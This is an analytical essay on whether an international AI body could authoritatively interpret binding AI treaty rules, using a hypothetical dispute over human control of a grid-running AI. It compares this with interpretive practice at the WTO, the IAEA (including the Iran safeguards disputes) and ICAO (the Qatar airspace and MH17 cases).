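# Could an International AI Body Interpret Binding Rules for AI?

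## What it means to interpret a binding rule

International law has no legislature, and no court whose jurisdiction every state must accept. States make most of its written rules by treaty, and a treaty binds only the states that agree to it. Many treaties also set up a standing body (an agency, a committee, or a regular meeting of the parties) to oversee the rules. Some of these bodies have the power to settle what the rules mean. Others don't, though a few of them have ended up doing so anyway.

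Governments now have several international bodies for artificial intelligence (AI). The UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. National AI safety institutes cooperate through a network, and the World AI Cooperation Organization started in Shanghai in July 2026. Other bodies have only been proposed, often modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. It is much less clear whether any of these bodies has, or could gain, interpretive authority. Interpretive authority is the power to say what a binding norm means in a way that others must accept, or that everyone in practice expects them to accept. A binding norm is a rule that those it covers have a legal duty to follow, such as an article of a treaty in force.

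So far, there are few binding international rules on AI to interpret. Of the international instruments on AI that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) surveys, only the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI binds the states that ratify it. The rest are soft law, principles and codes that carry no legal duty. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) likewise calls the convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, the only binding international treaty on AI. The convention's principles are abstract, however, and the more abstract a rule is, the more its meaning depends on who interprets it.

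### Five jobs

Proposals for an international AI body tend to give it several tasks at once, which makes interpretation easy to overlook. It helps to distinguish five tasks. Advising means telling states what the evidence is and what they might do about it, though they remain free to ignore the advice. Setting standards means writing detailed specifications, which stay voluntary until a binding text refers to them (incorporation by reference). Verifying facts means establishing what happened, such as which model ran, on whose machines, and with whose approval. Finding a breach means deciding that what happened violated the rule. Interpreting means deciding what the rule requires, sometimes for one case and sometimes for every later case as well.

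*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews a proposal by Trager and others for an International AI Organisation that would develop standards and monitor compliance. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) praises the IAEA for its inspections and technical assistance and the World Trade Organization (WTO) for uniform enforcement and arbitral awards, though inspecting and settling disputes are quite different functions. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) identifies four functions in proposals based on the nuclear model: setting safety standards, monitoring compliance, implementing safeguards and facilitating verification. Interpretation is not among them. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives a "Coalition Technical Body" the task of "maintaining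 and clarifying limits" on AI research, development and deployment. Clarifying a limit means interpreting it, so this treaty does provide for interpretation, though under a technical label.

### A test dispute

Suppose a treaty requires AI to stay under human direction and control. State A lets a locally adapted model run its power grid, and its engineers can intervene only after the model has acted. State B objects that this violates the universal floor, the minimum limits on AI that would apply everywhere regardless of local law or custom. State A replies that how people supervise a grid falls under local discretion, a state's freedom to make its own decisions above the floor.

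The two states agree about the facts, so inspectors could visit the control room, read the logs and confirm every detail without resolving the dispute.

Nobody can find a breach without interpreting the rule. *Article 31*, a chapter of legal commentary on treaty interpretation, says that whoever applies a rule must already have some understanding of its scope and content. Pellet, in *Canons of Interpretation under the Vienna Convention*, calls interpretation an unavoidable part of applying the law in any legal order. The political scientist Canfil (2026), in *Convergent Flexibility*, divides the assessment of compliance into monitoring, which means collecting facts, and verification, which means mapping those facts onto the meaning of the law. Canfil regards verification as inherently subjective.

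Writers on AI use "verification" more loosely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines verification mechanisms as processes or tools that raise one party's confidence that the other is following the agreed rules, typically by detecting violations. This definition works well enough when the rule is a numerical limit. If a treaty caps the computing power of a training run, measuring the power used mostly settles whether a party complied. But somebody has to decide what human control means before any measurement can detect its loss.

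So a body that can find breaches, as the IAEA's Board of Governors can, interprets the rules whether or not its founding text mentions interpretation. (The founding text is the treaty, statute or resolution that creates a body and sets its powers.) But interpreting a rule does not require finding a breach, since states can agree on what a rule means when nobody has broken it.

### How lawyers read a treaty

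Articles 31 to 33 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties set out the standard method for interpreting a treaty. Under Article 31, an interpreter reads the treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. The context includes the preamble, the annexes and any agreement that all the parties made in connection with concluding the treaty. The interpreter must also take account of later agreements among the parties about the treaty's meaning, later practice that establishes such an agreement, and other rules of international law that apply between them. A term has a special meaning if the parties intended it to.

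Each state in the test dispute could make a reasonable case by this method. State B would argue that, in ordinary speech, a person who can act only after an event does not control it. State A would answer that a factory manager controls a plant without approving every valve movement. If another article of the treaty required human approval before a weapon is used, the absence of that wording from the general rule would help State A. A preamble about preventing irreversible harm would help State B.

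Article 32 lets interpreters consult the drafting history and the circumstances in which states concluded the treaty, either to confirm a reading or to determine the meaning when Article 31 leaves it obscure or leads to an absurd result. Under Article 33, each authentic language version has equal authority unless the treaty provides otherwise, and interpreters presume that the terms mean the same in every version. If the versions still differ, interpreters adopt the meaning that best reconciles them in view of the treaty's purpose. This could matter a good deal here, because the French *contrôle* often means checking or inspection, which a person can do afterwards.

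These rules are also customary international law, so they apply to states that never joined the Convention, according to conclusions annexed to the UN General Assembly's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2019). The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for codifying international law, wrote the conclusions. Its 2018 commentary describes interpretation as a "single combined operation" with no hierarchy among the means in Article 31. The interpreter considers them all together and gives each its proper weight. This method rules out bad arguments, but sometimes more than one good argument remains.

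How much competent readers disagree about a rule depends partly on its drafting. Canfil commissioned 450 national security law professionals to write advisory briefs on the legality of a hypothetical new technology. The experiment varied the precision of the treaty, the novelty of the technology and whether the client government badly wanted permission. General wording, which names a broad category, led the readers to more similar conclusions, even when the technology was new and the client's interests favored a different reading. Vague wording, which leaves the boundary of a category unclear, leaves more room for disagreement. In the invented treaty, "AI" is general, so State A can hardly deny that the term covers its grid model. The two states disagree over the vague phrase "under human direction and control".

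### Who may give a reading

The states that made a treaty can later agree on what it means. The Commission calls this a subsequent agreement and considers it an "authentic" means of interpretation. It also concludes that such an agreement may narrow or widen the discretion that a treaty leaves to the parties, which closely fits the test dispute. The parties could therefore agree, without amending the treaty, that control over a power grid means the ability to stop an action in advance, or that each state may choose. They could do so at a conference of the parties, the regular meeting of the states bound by a treaty, provided that the decision expresses real agreement on the meaning. The 1.5 °C reading of the Paris Agreement on climate change rests partly on decisions of this kind.

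Such an agreement may not settle the matter. An interpreter must take it into account, but the International Law Commission does not go as far as saying that it overrides everything else. A commentary from the European Society of International Law (ESIL) concedes that a mainstream lawyer would struggle to show, from rules or precedents, why it should. States that want certainty can make such agreements binding in the treaty itself. The North American Free Trade Agreement, for example, provided that an interpretation by its intergovernmental commission would bind the tribunals hearing investors' claims.

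A subsequent agreement requires a common understanding that the parties know of and accept, and by this point State A has no reason to accept one under which its own grid breaks the rule.

A court or tribunal can decide a dispute even if one side objects, but only if both sides have consented to its jurisdiction, in the treaty or afterwards. Some courts also give advisory opinions, which answer legal questions that an authorised body asks. These opinions are not binding in themselves, but lawyers often treat them as authoritative.

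Finally, an organ of an international organisation may interpret its own powers. The classic authority is an advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice, *Certain Expenses of the U.N.* (1962). The General Assembly had asked whether the costs of UN operations in the Middle East and the Congo were "expenses of the Organization" under Article 17 of the UN Charter, which the Assembly could divide among the members. Opponents argued that peace and security were the Security Council's responsibility and that the Assembly could not charge members for them. According to the Court's summary, it held by nine votes to five that the costs were such expenses. It found that the text had no adjective limiting "expenses" and that the Charter gave the Security Council primary, not exclusive, responsibility for peace. It also noted that budget resolutions had provided for similar spending every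 year since 1947.

The Court also made a side remark that is still relevant after the dispute over money ended. Because the drafters of the Charter had rejected proposals to give the Court the final say on what the Charter means, the Court reasoned that "each organ must, in the first place at least, determine its own jurisdiction". Action that serves one of the UN's stated purposes would be presumed valid.

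This has limited relevance to AI, because the Assembly was exercising a power over the budget that the Charter already made binding on members. A scientific panel that interprets its own mandate broadly can cover more topics in its reports, but it gains no authority over State A's grid.

The argument continued after the Court gave its opinion. United Nations records of the Assembly's budget committee show that the Secretary-General asked delegates to respect the Court's view, as the principal organs had always respected one another's decisions. One delegate called the legal side of the question finally settled and was pleased that some delegations that had disagreed had changed their position. Another speaker still described the financing as a violation of the Charter.

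### An express power that nobody used

Article IX:2 of the WTO's founding text explicitly gives the Ministerial Conference and the General Council, where all members sit, the "exclusive authority" to adopt interpretations of the WTO agreements. Adopting an interpretation requires the support of three quarters of the members. For the main trade agreements, it also requires a recommendation from the council that oversees the agreement in question. Members may not use this power to undermine the rules on amendment.

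In thirty years, WTO members have not adopted a single interpretation under the provision that authorizes them to interpret the organization's agreements. *Arrested norm development* (Lamp, 2025) gives several reasons. A 1991 draft granted the authority to interpret, with majority voting as the default, but negotiators then kept adding conditions. A former US negotiator recalled that the United States had wanted the provision to be unusable. Members also expected trade concessions in return for agreeing to an interpretation, even one that would only restore the original bargain.

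Meanwhile, the WTO's panels and its Appellate Body could not settle disputes without interpreting the agreements, so they became the main developers of WTO law. The United States, unhappy with the results, eventually blocked new appointments until the Appellate Body had too few members to hear appeals. The episode is a warning for anyone drafting the founding text of an AI body. WTO members formally held the power to interpret the agreements, but in practice it went to the bodies that had to decide the cases, and the members then rejected the outcome.

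### Rules for states, limits in models

Even an undisputed reading of a treaty does not apply directly to an AI system, because treaties bind states. *Governance by Design* (2026) identifies this as the crucial limitation of the Council of Europe convention, which creates obligations for states but none for AI agents, platforms or protocols. Developers are the ones who build limits into the models, using documents such as a "constitution" or "Model Spec" that describe how a model should behave.

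If State B won, the ruling would bind only State A. Article 27 of the Vienna Convention would bar State A from using its domestic law as an excuse. It would have to change its law or its licence conditions, and the developer would have to change the model. At each step, somebody would restate "control" in new words and so interpret it again. The developer's interpretation may determine what happens on the grid, but it has little legal weight. Under the conclusions that the UN General Assembly annexed, what companies do is not subsequent practice, although it can help in assessing the practice of the parties.

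*Treaty-Following AI* proposes AI agents that carry out a state's instructions except where doing so would breach a designated treaty. Such an agent would have to interpret the treaty for itself, using either the Vienna rules or special rules backed by an arbitral or adjudicatory body. The question of who has the final say on the treaty's meaning would remain, and would be more pressing because many agents could act on a mistaken reading before anyone corrected it.

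### Five questions

To find out whether a body has interpretive authority over a rule, one has to ask five things.

1. Is there a binding text? Without one there is no duty to interpret. A treaty also creates no obligations for a state that stays outside it, so a floor made by treaty is universal only if every state joins or the norm becomes custom.
2. Does the body have a mandate to interpret it? The mandate may be express, as in Article IX:2, or it may come with a power to find breaches or decide disputes.
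3. Who may bring a question? The General Assembly could put the matter of the peacekeeping costs to the Court. A member state that refused to pay could not have done so alone, and State B may find itself in the same position.
4. What legal effect does the answer have? It may bind, as the North American commission's interpretations bound tribunals. It may be something that later interpreters must take into account, or it may be mere advice.
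5. Do those concerned accept it? A binding ruling might change nothing in State A's control rooms, while a recommendation might change a good deal if the neighbours who buy State A's electricity insisted on it.

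## The nuclear agency and the meaning of its safeguards rules

The answers to these five questions at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) depend on which text is in dispute. The IAEA uses safeguards, which are accounting rules and inspections, to check that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), every party without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all its nuclear material, and each signs its own safeguards agreement with the Agency. A state's duties come from the treaty, its safeguards agreement and the technical arrangements attached to that agreement. The Agency's powers come partly from the agreement and partly from the Agency's founding text, its Statute.

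### Who decides under each text

Under Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The Board calls on the state to remedy "any non-compliance which it finds to have occurred" and reports it to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state does not correct the breach within a reasonable time, the Board may cut off nuclear assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment.

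The Statute does not define non-compliance. Fisher and Mayhew (2023), in *Safeguards Non-Compliance and the Utility of Arbitration Under Safeguards Agreements*, write that this has raised questions since safeguards began, such as how severe a violation must be and whether the Director General may hold back an inspector's report. In practice the Board, made up of 35 governments, decides what the word means each time it votes. Some governments have seats because of their advanced nuclear technology, and the General Conference, where all members sit, elects the rest. The Board can find a state in non-compliance by a simple majority of those present and voting, whereas the Agency's budget needs two thirds.

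Disputes about the interpretation or application of the Statute itself go to the International Court of Justice under Article XVII if negotiation does not settle them, unless the parties concerned agree on something else. The Board and the General Conference may also ask the Court for an advisory opinion if the UN General Assembly authorizes them to. But only states can be parties to a contested case before the Court, so a state that objected to the Board's reading could not sue the Agency there. It would have to sue another member state, and the case would have to concern the Statute.

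Most disputes concern a state's own safeguards agreement. For NPT states, these agreements follow a model, INFCIRC/153 (text hosted by the Federation of American Scientists). The Board's main power comes from paragraph 19, which lets it make the reports described in Article XII.C if it concludes that inspectors cannot confirm that all the nuclear material has stayed out of weapons. Before acting, the Board must consider how much assurance the existing safeguards provide and give the state every reasonable opportunity to offer further reassurance.

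This test is easier to meet than one requiring a finding that a state diverted nuclear material. In June 2026, Iran's diplomats stressed in *Key Arguments and Counterarguments Concerning the U.S.-E3 Proposed Draft Resolution* that more than two decades of inspections had produced no report of the diversion of even one gram. That may be true, but paragraph 19 requires only that inspectors be unable to rule out diversion.

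Paragraphs 20 to 22 deal with disagreements about meaning. The state and the Agency must consult about any question of interpretation if either asks. The state may also have the Board consider the question and may take part in the discussion. If the dispute continues, either side can take it to a tribunal of three arbitrators. Each side chooses one, and those two choose the chairman. A side cannot block the process by refusing to choose, because the President of the International Court of Justice can then make the appointment. The tribunal's decisions bind both sides.

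Paragraph 22 makes one exception, for the most important disputes. A state cannot seek arbitration over a Board finding under paragraph 19 or over what the Board does in response. According to Fisher and Mayhew, the negotiators debated whether arbitrators should hear disputes about possible diversion and decided that this would weaken the Agency's power to judge non-compliance. An independent tribunal may therefore rule on how often inspectors can visit a reactor, but governments decide by vote whether the state has failed to show that its program is peaceful.

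A finding of non-compliance under Article XII.C is not, on its face, a finding under paragraph 19, so a state could argue that arbitrators may review it. The Board's June 2025 resolution on Iran left little room for that argument, because the Board made both findings in it.

Even outside the exception, nobody has ever used arbitration. Fisher and Mayhew think any request would be highly political. If the Agency lost, its credibility would suffer, and other states might bring weak cases to waste its time. A state cannot start an arbitration over another state's agreement, since each agreement is between the Agency and one state. If the treaty in the test dispute followed this model, State B could take its complaint about the power grid only to the Board, where it would need a majority.

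### When a state must declare a new plant

The longest-running dispute about the meaning of these rules concerns a deadline. Paragraph 42 of the model agreement requires a state to give the Agency design information on a new facility "as early as possible" before nuclear material enters it. Code 3.1 of the Subsidiary Arrangements, the technical document that the Agency and the state work out together, sets the exact time limit. The original Code 3.1 set it at 180 days before the material arrived. Ford explains in New Paradigms Forum's *IAEA Legal Standards* that this left inspectors too little time to prepare proper safeguards. In 1992 the Board adopted a stricter version that requires a state to provide preliminary information as soon as it decides to build or authorizes construction, whichever comes first.

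Iran accepted the modified Code 3.1 by letter in February 2003. In March 2007 it wrote again to say it would return to the 180-day rule, arguing that its parliament had never ratified the change. In 2011 an Iranian official went further and called the code "merely a suggestion", according to South Asian Voices.

The Agency's answer relied on Article 39 of Iran's safeguards agreement, under which the two sides can change the Subsidiary Arrangements by agreement. On this reading, Iran could not cancel the new deadline alone, just as the Agency could not have imposed it alone. Ford adds that Iran's parliament had ratified the safeguards agreement, including Article 39. The Agency's argument is the stronger one, given Article 27 of the Vienna Convention, but it assumes that the Subsidiary Arrangements bind states, which is disputed. Arms Control Wonk's *Acton vs Joyner* (2010) describes an exchange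 in which James Acton, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, treated the Arrangements as contracts between the Agency and the state, while the lawyer Dan Joyner concluded that they may have no legal force.

The Agency's Legal Adviser gave the most careful answer, in reply to a question at the Board in March 2009. According to the IAEA's *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009), Iran's return to the old deadline was inconsistent with its obligations under the Subsidiary Arrangements, but it was difficult to call this a breach of the safeguards agreement itself. This was because Article 42 of that agreement, which corresponds to paragraph 42 of the model, is broadly phrased, and the Agency had accepted the 180-day rule as satisfying it for some 22 years before 1992. The Legal Adviser was firmer about Iran's refusal to let inspectors check the design of its reactor at Arak, because the agreement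 itself gives the Agency a continuing right to do so, whatever the deadline in Code 3.1.

Six months later, the world learned that Iran was building an enrichment plant near Qom, which gave the dispute a concrete case. The United States claimed that construction had begun before March 2007, when Iran still accepted the new deadline. The Carnegie Endowment (2009) argued that the charge of non-compliance stood even if Iran had decided to build the plant later, because Iran had no right to change the arrangements alone. This argument went further than the Legal Adviser had, since it treated a breach of the arrangements as enough for non-compliance.

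No tribunal ever chose between these readings, although this dispute fell outside the exception in paragraph 22 and either side could have forced arbitration. In 2010, Security Council resolution 1929 required Iran to apply the modified code, which gave Iran a new duty without settling what the old one had meant. Iran applied the code under the 2015 nuclear deal and stopped in February 2021. It described applying the code as a voluntary measure. The Council's resolutions came back into force in September 2025, though Iran denies that this was lawful. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a June resolution, the IAEA's Board again stressed Iran's "legal obligation to implement modified Code 3.1".

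The deadline has practical consequences. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 12, 2025, and inspectors planned to visit on June 13, the day Israel began bombing. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes a confidential report in which the Agency says it still does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. Design information includes a facility's location, so an earlier declaration would have told the Agency at least where the plant was.

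### Declared and undeclared material

A wider argument concerned the purpose of safeguards. One could read the model agreement as a system for auditing a state's own declarations. The state submits an initial report, the Agency builds an inventory from it, and inspectors on routine inspections visit only agreed "strategic points" to compare records with material. The Agency must also request only the information it needs. On this narrow reading, inspectors have no authority to search for anything a state has not reported.

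The broad reading starts from paragraph 2, which gives the Agency a right and an obligation to ensure that safeguards apply to "all" nuclear material in "all" peaceful nuclear activities. If a state could exempt material from safeguards by not reporting it, the word "all" would have very little effect. Paragraph 73 also allows special inspections when the state's information is inadequate, and these may cover places that routine inspectors cannot visit. However, the state has to agree to the extra access. If it refuses, the disagreement goes to the Board or to arbitration, unless the Board decides that action is urgent.

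This question became pressing in 1991, after inspectors discovered that Iraq had a secret weapons program with hidden facilities beside declared ones. In 1992 the Board reaffirmed the Agency's right to make special inspections and to ensure that all nuclear material in peaceful use was under safeguards. A year later North Korea refused a special inspection, and the Board reported it to the Security Council. In 1995 the Board confirmed that the Agency should verify that states' declarations are complete as well as correct. The Model Additional Protocol of 1997 gives inspectors more information and wider access in the states that accept it.

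The Board settled the purpose of safeguards by interpretation, but new powers of access needed the consent of each state. The Board had no express mandate to issue interpretations that bind every state with a safeguards agreement. Its reading prevailed because the Agency applied it, most states went along with it, and Iraq had made the narrow reading hard to defend. A few lawyers still reject it. Special inspections have become so politically charged that, as of Fisher and Mayhew's paper, the Agency had not invoked its right to conduct them since North Korea's refusal.

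### The votes on Iran

On September 24, 2005, the Board found that Iran's failures and breaches constituted non-compliance. The Acronym Institute's *IAEA Resolution on Iran's 'non compliance' with NPT safeguards* (2005) gives the vote as 22 to 1, with 12 abstentions. Kerr's *IAEA Cites Iran on Safeguards Failures* reports that Venezuela voted against and that Russia and China abstained. The Board set no date for reporting this to the Security Council and waited until February 2006 to do so. The Council then ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and imposed sanctions when Iran did not comply.

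The Board made the second finding on June 12, 2025, by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Russia, China and Burkina Faso opposed it, and two members did not vote, according to DW. The Board based the finding on Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material at several undeclared locations, so the finding depended on the broad reading of safeguards. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the day after the vote, the United States later joined the attacks, and Iran suspended cooperation with the Agency.

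In November 2025 the Board voted to demand information about Iran's enriched uranium and its bombed sites. In June 2026 it voted again, recalling the earlier finding and regretting that Iran had not remedied its non-compliance. On September 9, 2026, it voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China can veto any action there, and action is unlikely, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). In the quarter before the Board's November meeting, inspectors visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026).

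The September vote also exposed a disagreement about the Board's powers. The four Western sponsors told the Board that the Statute required it to report non-compliance. Their statement, in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), lists the meetings at which the Board had put off doing so. In 2009, however, the Legal Adviser had told the Board that under Iran's safeguards agreement it "may" report, and that the term "non-compliance" triggers no obligatory action. Iran, Russia and China said that the decision had no legal basis. Each position has some support in the texts or in Iran's account of the facts, but fifteen months of delay are more consistent with the Legal Adviser's view than with a strict duty.

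Iran mainly argues that war has changed what the agreement can require. In its June 2026 paper, Iran says there is no legal, technical or operational basis for expecting normal safeguards until the attacks and threats end. Even then, it says, Iran and the Agency would need to agree on new procedures for damaged sites. In Iran Daily, an Iranian speaker argued that wartime destruction was a reason to amend the agreement and complained that the other side considered Article 68 sufficient. The corresponding paragraph of the model agreement requires a special report without delay when an unusual incident may have caused a loss of nuclear material.

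This argument has some force. Fisher and Mayhew observed in 2023 that the Agency would probably be unable to verify non-diversion in an active war zone, and that a definition of non-compliance covering such cases would be too broad. But the model agreement provides for unusual circumstances. If a state decides that they require longer limits on access, it and the Agency must promptly make arrangements that let the Agency do its job. Iran can fairly ask for special procedures under that provision, but that is different from suspending its duties until it is satisfied with the security situation. The war also cannot explain the Board's June 2025 finding, which was made the day before the bombing started.

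### South Korea, Egypt and the charge of selectivity

Iran also accuses the Board of serving as a foreign policy tool for certain powers. Two cases from around the time of the Board's first finding against Iran help test this accusation. In 2004 South Korea disclosed that its scientists had enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium with lasers in 2000 and separated a small amount of plutonium in the early 1980s, all without telling the Agency. The Director General expressed serious concern, which the Board shared, but the Board made no finding of non-compliance. In early 2005 the Agency reported that Egypt had failed to declare nuclear material, experiments and facilities, and the Board again made no finding of non-compliance.

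Iran's case did differ from South Korea's and Egypt's. Iran had hidden a much larger program, including enrichment, for nearly two decades, and its explanations kept changing. South Korea and Egypt cooperated once their failures came to light. Under paragraph 19, the Board must consider how much assurance it has and what the state has done to reassure it, so a state's cooperation is a legally relevant reason for leniency. Fisher and Mayhew likewise write that some violations were not referred because the state clarified them quickly, cooperated well or caused Board members little concern. The last reason is harder to defend as a legal standard, because governments tend to worry less about friendly states.

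Romania makes a better comparison. In 1992 its new government asked for a special inspection because it suspected that the Ceaușescu regime had separated plutonium in 1985 without declaring it. The Board reported the case to the Security Council for information. Romania had volunteered the problem, the quantity was small and the activity was over, as was broadly true of South Korea. The obvious difference is that the report on Romania embarrassed only a fallen dictatorship, whereas one on South Korea would have embarrassed a sitting government and an ally of the United States. The legal test alone cannot easily explain the two outcomes, though this does not prove bias.

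The charge fits the Board's treatment of Iran itself less well. If the majority had only wanted to punish Iran, it could have acted in 2003, when the Director General first reported the breaches in detail, and it probably would not have waited from June 2025 to September 2026 to inform the Security Council. Politics affected the timing in Iran's favor as well as against it.

Defenders of the Board's discretion argue that it keeps states cooperating. A government that has found an old, undeclared experiment is more likely to report it if the case will not automatically go to the Security Council. South Korea, for example, made its disclosure as it prepared its first declaration under the Additional Protocol. Formal findings can also lead states to restrict the Agency's access. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that Iran responded to the June 2025 finding by announcing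 a new enrichment site, and to the November resolution by canceling an arrangement for renewed inspections. Yet holding back the referral for over a year did not restore access either. Leniency seems to work with states that want to clear their names, but those may be the states that least need monitoring.

*Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) looks at what happens when a state defies the inspectors. It compares Iran with cases before the chemical weapons agency, which suspended Syria's privileges in 2021 but depended on a Security Council where Russia protected Syria. Wasil concludes that such agencies provide valuable verification and that enforcement depends on the major powers. He describes the IAEA as a body that only does technical research, inspects and evaluates evidence. This fairly describes its inspectors but leaves out the governments on its Board, which decide what the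 evidence means in law.

An AI agency modeled on the IAEA would probably face more disputes of this kind, because human control can't be measured by weight as nuclear material can. The agency could at least require its board to give reasons for its decisions. The IAEA Board's resolutions recite facts and cite articles, but they don't explain why similar failures by another state led to no finding. In 2009, the IAEA's Legal Adviser took only three pages to distinguish a breach of the technical arrangements from a breach of the agreement itself, and a state that disagreed could see which step to contest.

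## Aviation and chemical weapons bodies that rule on disputed meanings

Nobody can appeal the most serious decisions of the IAEA's Board of Governors. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, also lets governments decide what its treaty means, but a state that loses can appeal to the International Court of Justice. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, allows no such appeal. Its member states narrowed a disputed exception in 2021 by voting on what it meant.

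### How the aviation Council decides disputes

The Chicago Convention of 1944 established ICAO and is the main treaty on international civil aviation. Chapter XVIII, which ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions* reproduces, gives the power to settle disputes to the ICAO Council, a body of 36 member states. If member states disagree about the interpretation or application of the Convention and its technical annexes, and negotiation fails, Article 84 allows any state concerned to ask the Council for a decision. The other side cannot block the case, because it accepted the procedure when it joined the Convention. A Council member may not vote on a dispute to which it is a party.

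Either side may then appeal to the Court or to an arbitral tribunal that the parties agree on, and must notify the Council within sixty days. The text still refers to the Court's predecessor, the Permanent Court of International Justice. Article 85 provides for arbitration if a party has not accepted the Court's Statute and the parties cannot agree on a tribunal. If one side does not name an arbitrator within three months, the President of the Council names one on its behalf.

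Under Article 86, an appeal suspends the Council's decision until the Court or tribunal rules, and that ruling is final. But decisions about whether an international airline complies with the Convention normally stay in effect during an appeal.

The penalties also treat airlines and states differently. Article 87 requires every member to close its airspace to an airline that the Council has found is defying a final decision, which could end the airline's international business. Article 88 requires the Assembly, where all 193 members sit, to suspend a defaulting state's voting power in the Assembly and the Council, but the state's flights can continue.

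### The Qatar airspace cases

In June 2017 Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates cut relations with Qatar and closed their airspace to Qatari aircraft. Qatar applied to the Council. The four states replied that the real dispute was about Qatar's alleged support for terrorism, and that closing their airspace was a lawful response to it. They argued that an aviation body had no authority to judge such matters. The Council rejected this objection, and the four states appealed.

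The Court issued two judgments on July 14, 2020, which *Appeal Relating to the Jurisdiction of the ICAO Council* (Papić, 2021) describes as nearly identical. One concerned the Chicago Convention and the other a 1944 agreement on transit rights, which Saudi Arabia had not joined. According to the American Society of International Law, the Court unanimously rejected both appeals and upheld the Council's jurisdiction by fifteen votes to one in each case. It reasoned that a disagreement about aviation rules does not stop being one because it is part of a wider political conflict, and that a state cannot take a case away from the Council by raising a defense under another part of international law.

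This reasoning would matter to any body interpreting an AI treaty. A government accused of breaking the treaty could nearly always answer that the real issue was national security or trade. If that answer ended the case, the body could decide very few disputes.

The four states had also complained that the Council voted by secret ballot, without discussion and without giving reasons. The Court saw no need to consider whether procedural faults could undo a decision that was correct in law. But it said it could best deal with future appeals if the Council explained its conclusions. The four states reopened their airspace in January 2021, before the Council had decided whether closing it was lawful.

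### Flight MH17 and the meaning of "war"

The Council first decided the merits of a dispute in 2025. The case concerned Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17, which a surface-to-air missile brought down over eastern Ukraine on July 17, 2014, killing all 298 people on board. Australia and the Netherlands applied to the Council in March 2022, accusing Russia of violating Article 3 bis of the Convention, which requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. Meduza's *U.N. aviation authority rules Russia responsible for 2014 downing of Malaysia Airlines* (2025) reports that after the Council ruled that it could hear the case, Russia stopped taking part in June 2024 because it did not recognize the Council's jurisdiction.

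On May 12, 2025, the Council ruled in favor of the two applicants. Euromaidan Press' *ICAO acknowledges Russia's responsibility for shooting down flight MH17* (2025) quotes the Dutch foreign ministry as saying a "significant majority" supported them. The Council issued its reasoned decision on June 30.

Russia denies responsibility for the crash and also disputes what the Convention means. Under Article 89, the Convention does not affect the "freedom of action" of states affected by a war, whether they are fighting or neutral. Russia calls this a military exclusion clause and argues that the Convention does not govern what states do in an armed conflict, so Article 3 bis did not apply to the missile. If that were right, the Council would have had no case to hear, because it can only settle disputes about the Convention.

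The Council read the two articles together. In the key paragraph of its decision, quoted in *Can an Aggressor Invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention* (Pezzano, 2026), it found that force that complies with the UN Charter does not violate Article 3 bis, and neither do operations in an armed conflict that comply with the laws of war. A state at war therefore has no general permission to shoot at airliners and must show that the particular attack was lawful under other rules.

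Russia's reading is closer to the wording of Article 89, which refers to "the provisions of this Convention" and makes no exception for Article 3 bis. But its consequences are hard to accept, because the second sentence of Article 89 gives the same freedom to any state that declares a national emergency and notifies the Council. If Russia were right, a government at peace could release itself from the Convention's ban on attacking airliners in this way. The Council's reading avoids this result, although the Council calls the provisions "clear" in its key paragraph when they take some work to reconcile.

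Pezzano also proposes that a state which starts a war by aggression cannot use Article 89 at all. He relies on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong, and on draft articles by the International Law Commission that stop an aggressor from suspending a treaty to its own benefit. He concedes that this limit would be hard to apply to MH17, because no authoritative body has determined that Russia was committing aggression in eastern Ukraine in July 2014.

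Russia appealed to the Court on September 18, 2025. It contested the decision on every ground, including jurisdiction, the applicable law, the facts and the procedure, according to AP (2025). In November 2026 the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman said that the appeal had nine grounds, that the case had reached the merits stage and that the Council's decision was frozen, as the news agency ПРАЙМ reported in *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026). Article 86 prescribes this freeze.

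Even if Russia loses and still refuses to comply, the penalty will be mild. Russia lost its Council seat in 2022 and failed to regain it in 2025, when it won 87 votes and needed 93, according to AVweb's *Russia ICAO Rejoin Bid Blocked*. Under Article 88, it would therefore lose only its vote in the Assembly. Meduza reported after the May vote that the Council would go on to consider compensation, which does not appear in Articles 84 to 88.

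### Can diplomats act as judges?

The Council's members are governments, and their delegates follow instructions from home. Judges are supposed to have no stake in a case, but several of the governments that ruled on MH17 had imposed sanctions on Russia. The Russian foreign ministry calls the Council politically biased and controlled by the West. Even a state that disagrees could worry about letting its enemies' diplomats decide what a treaty means.

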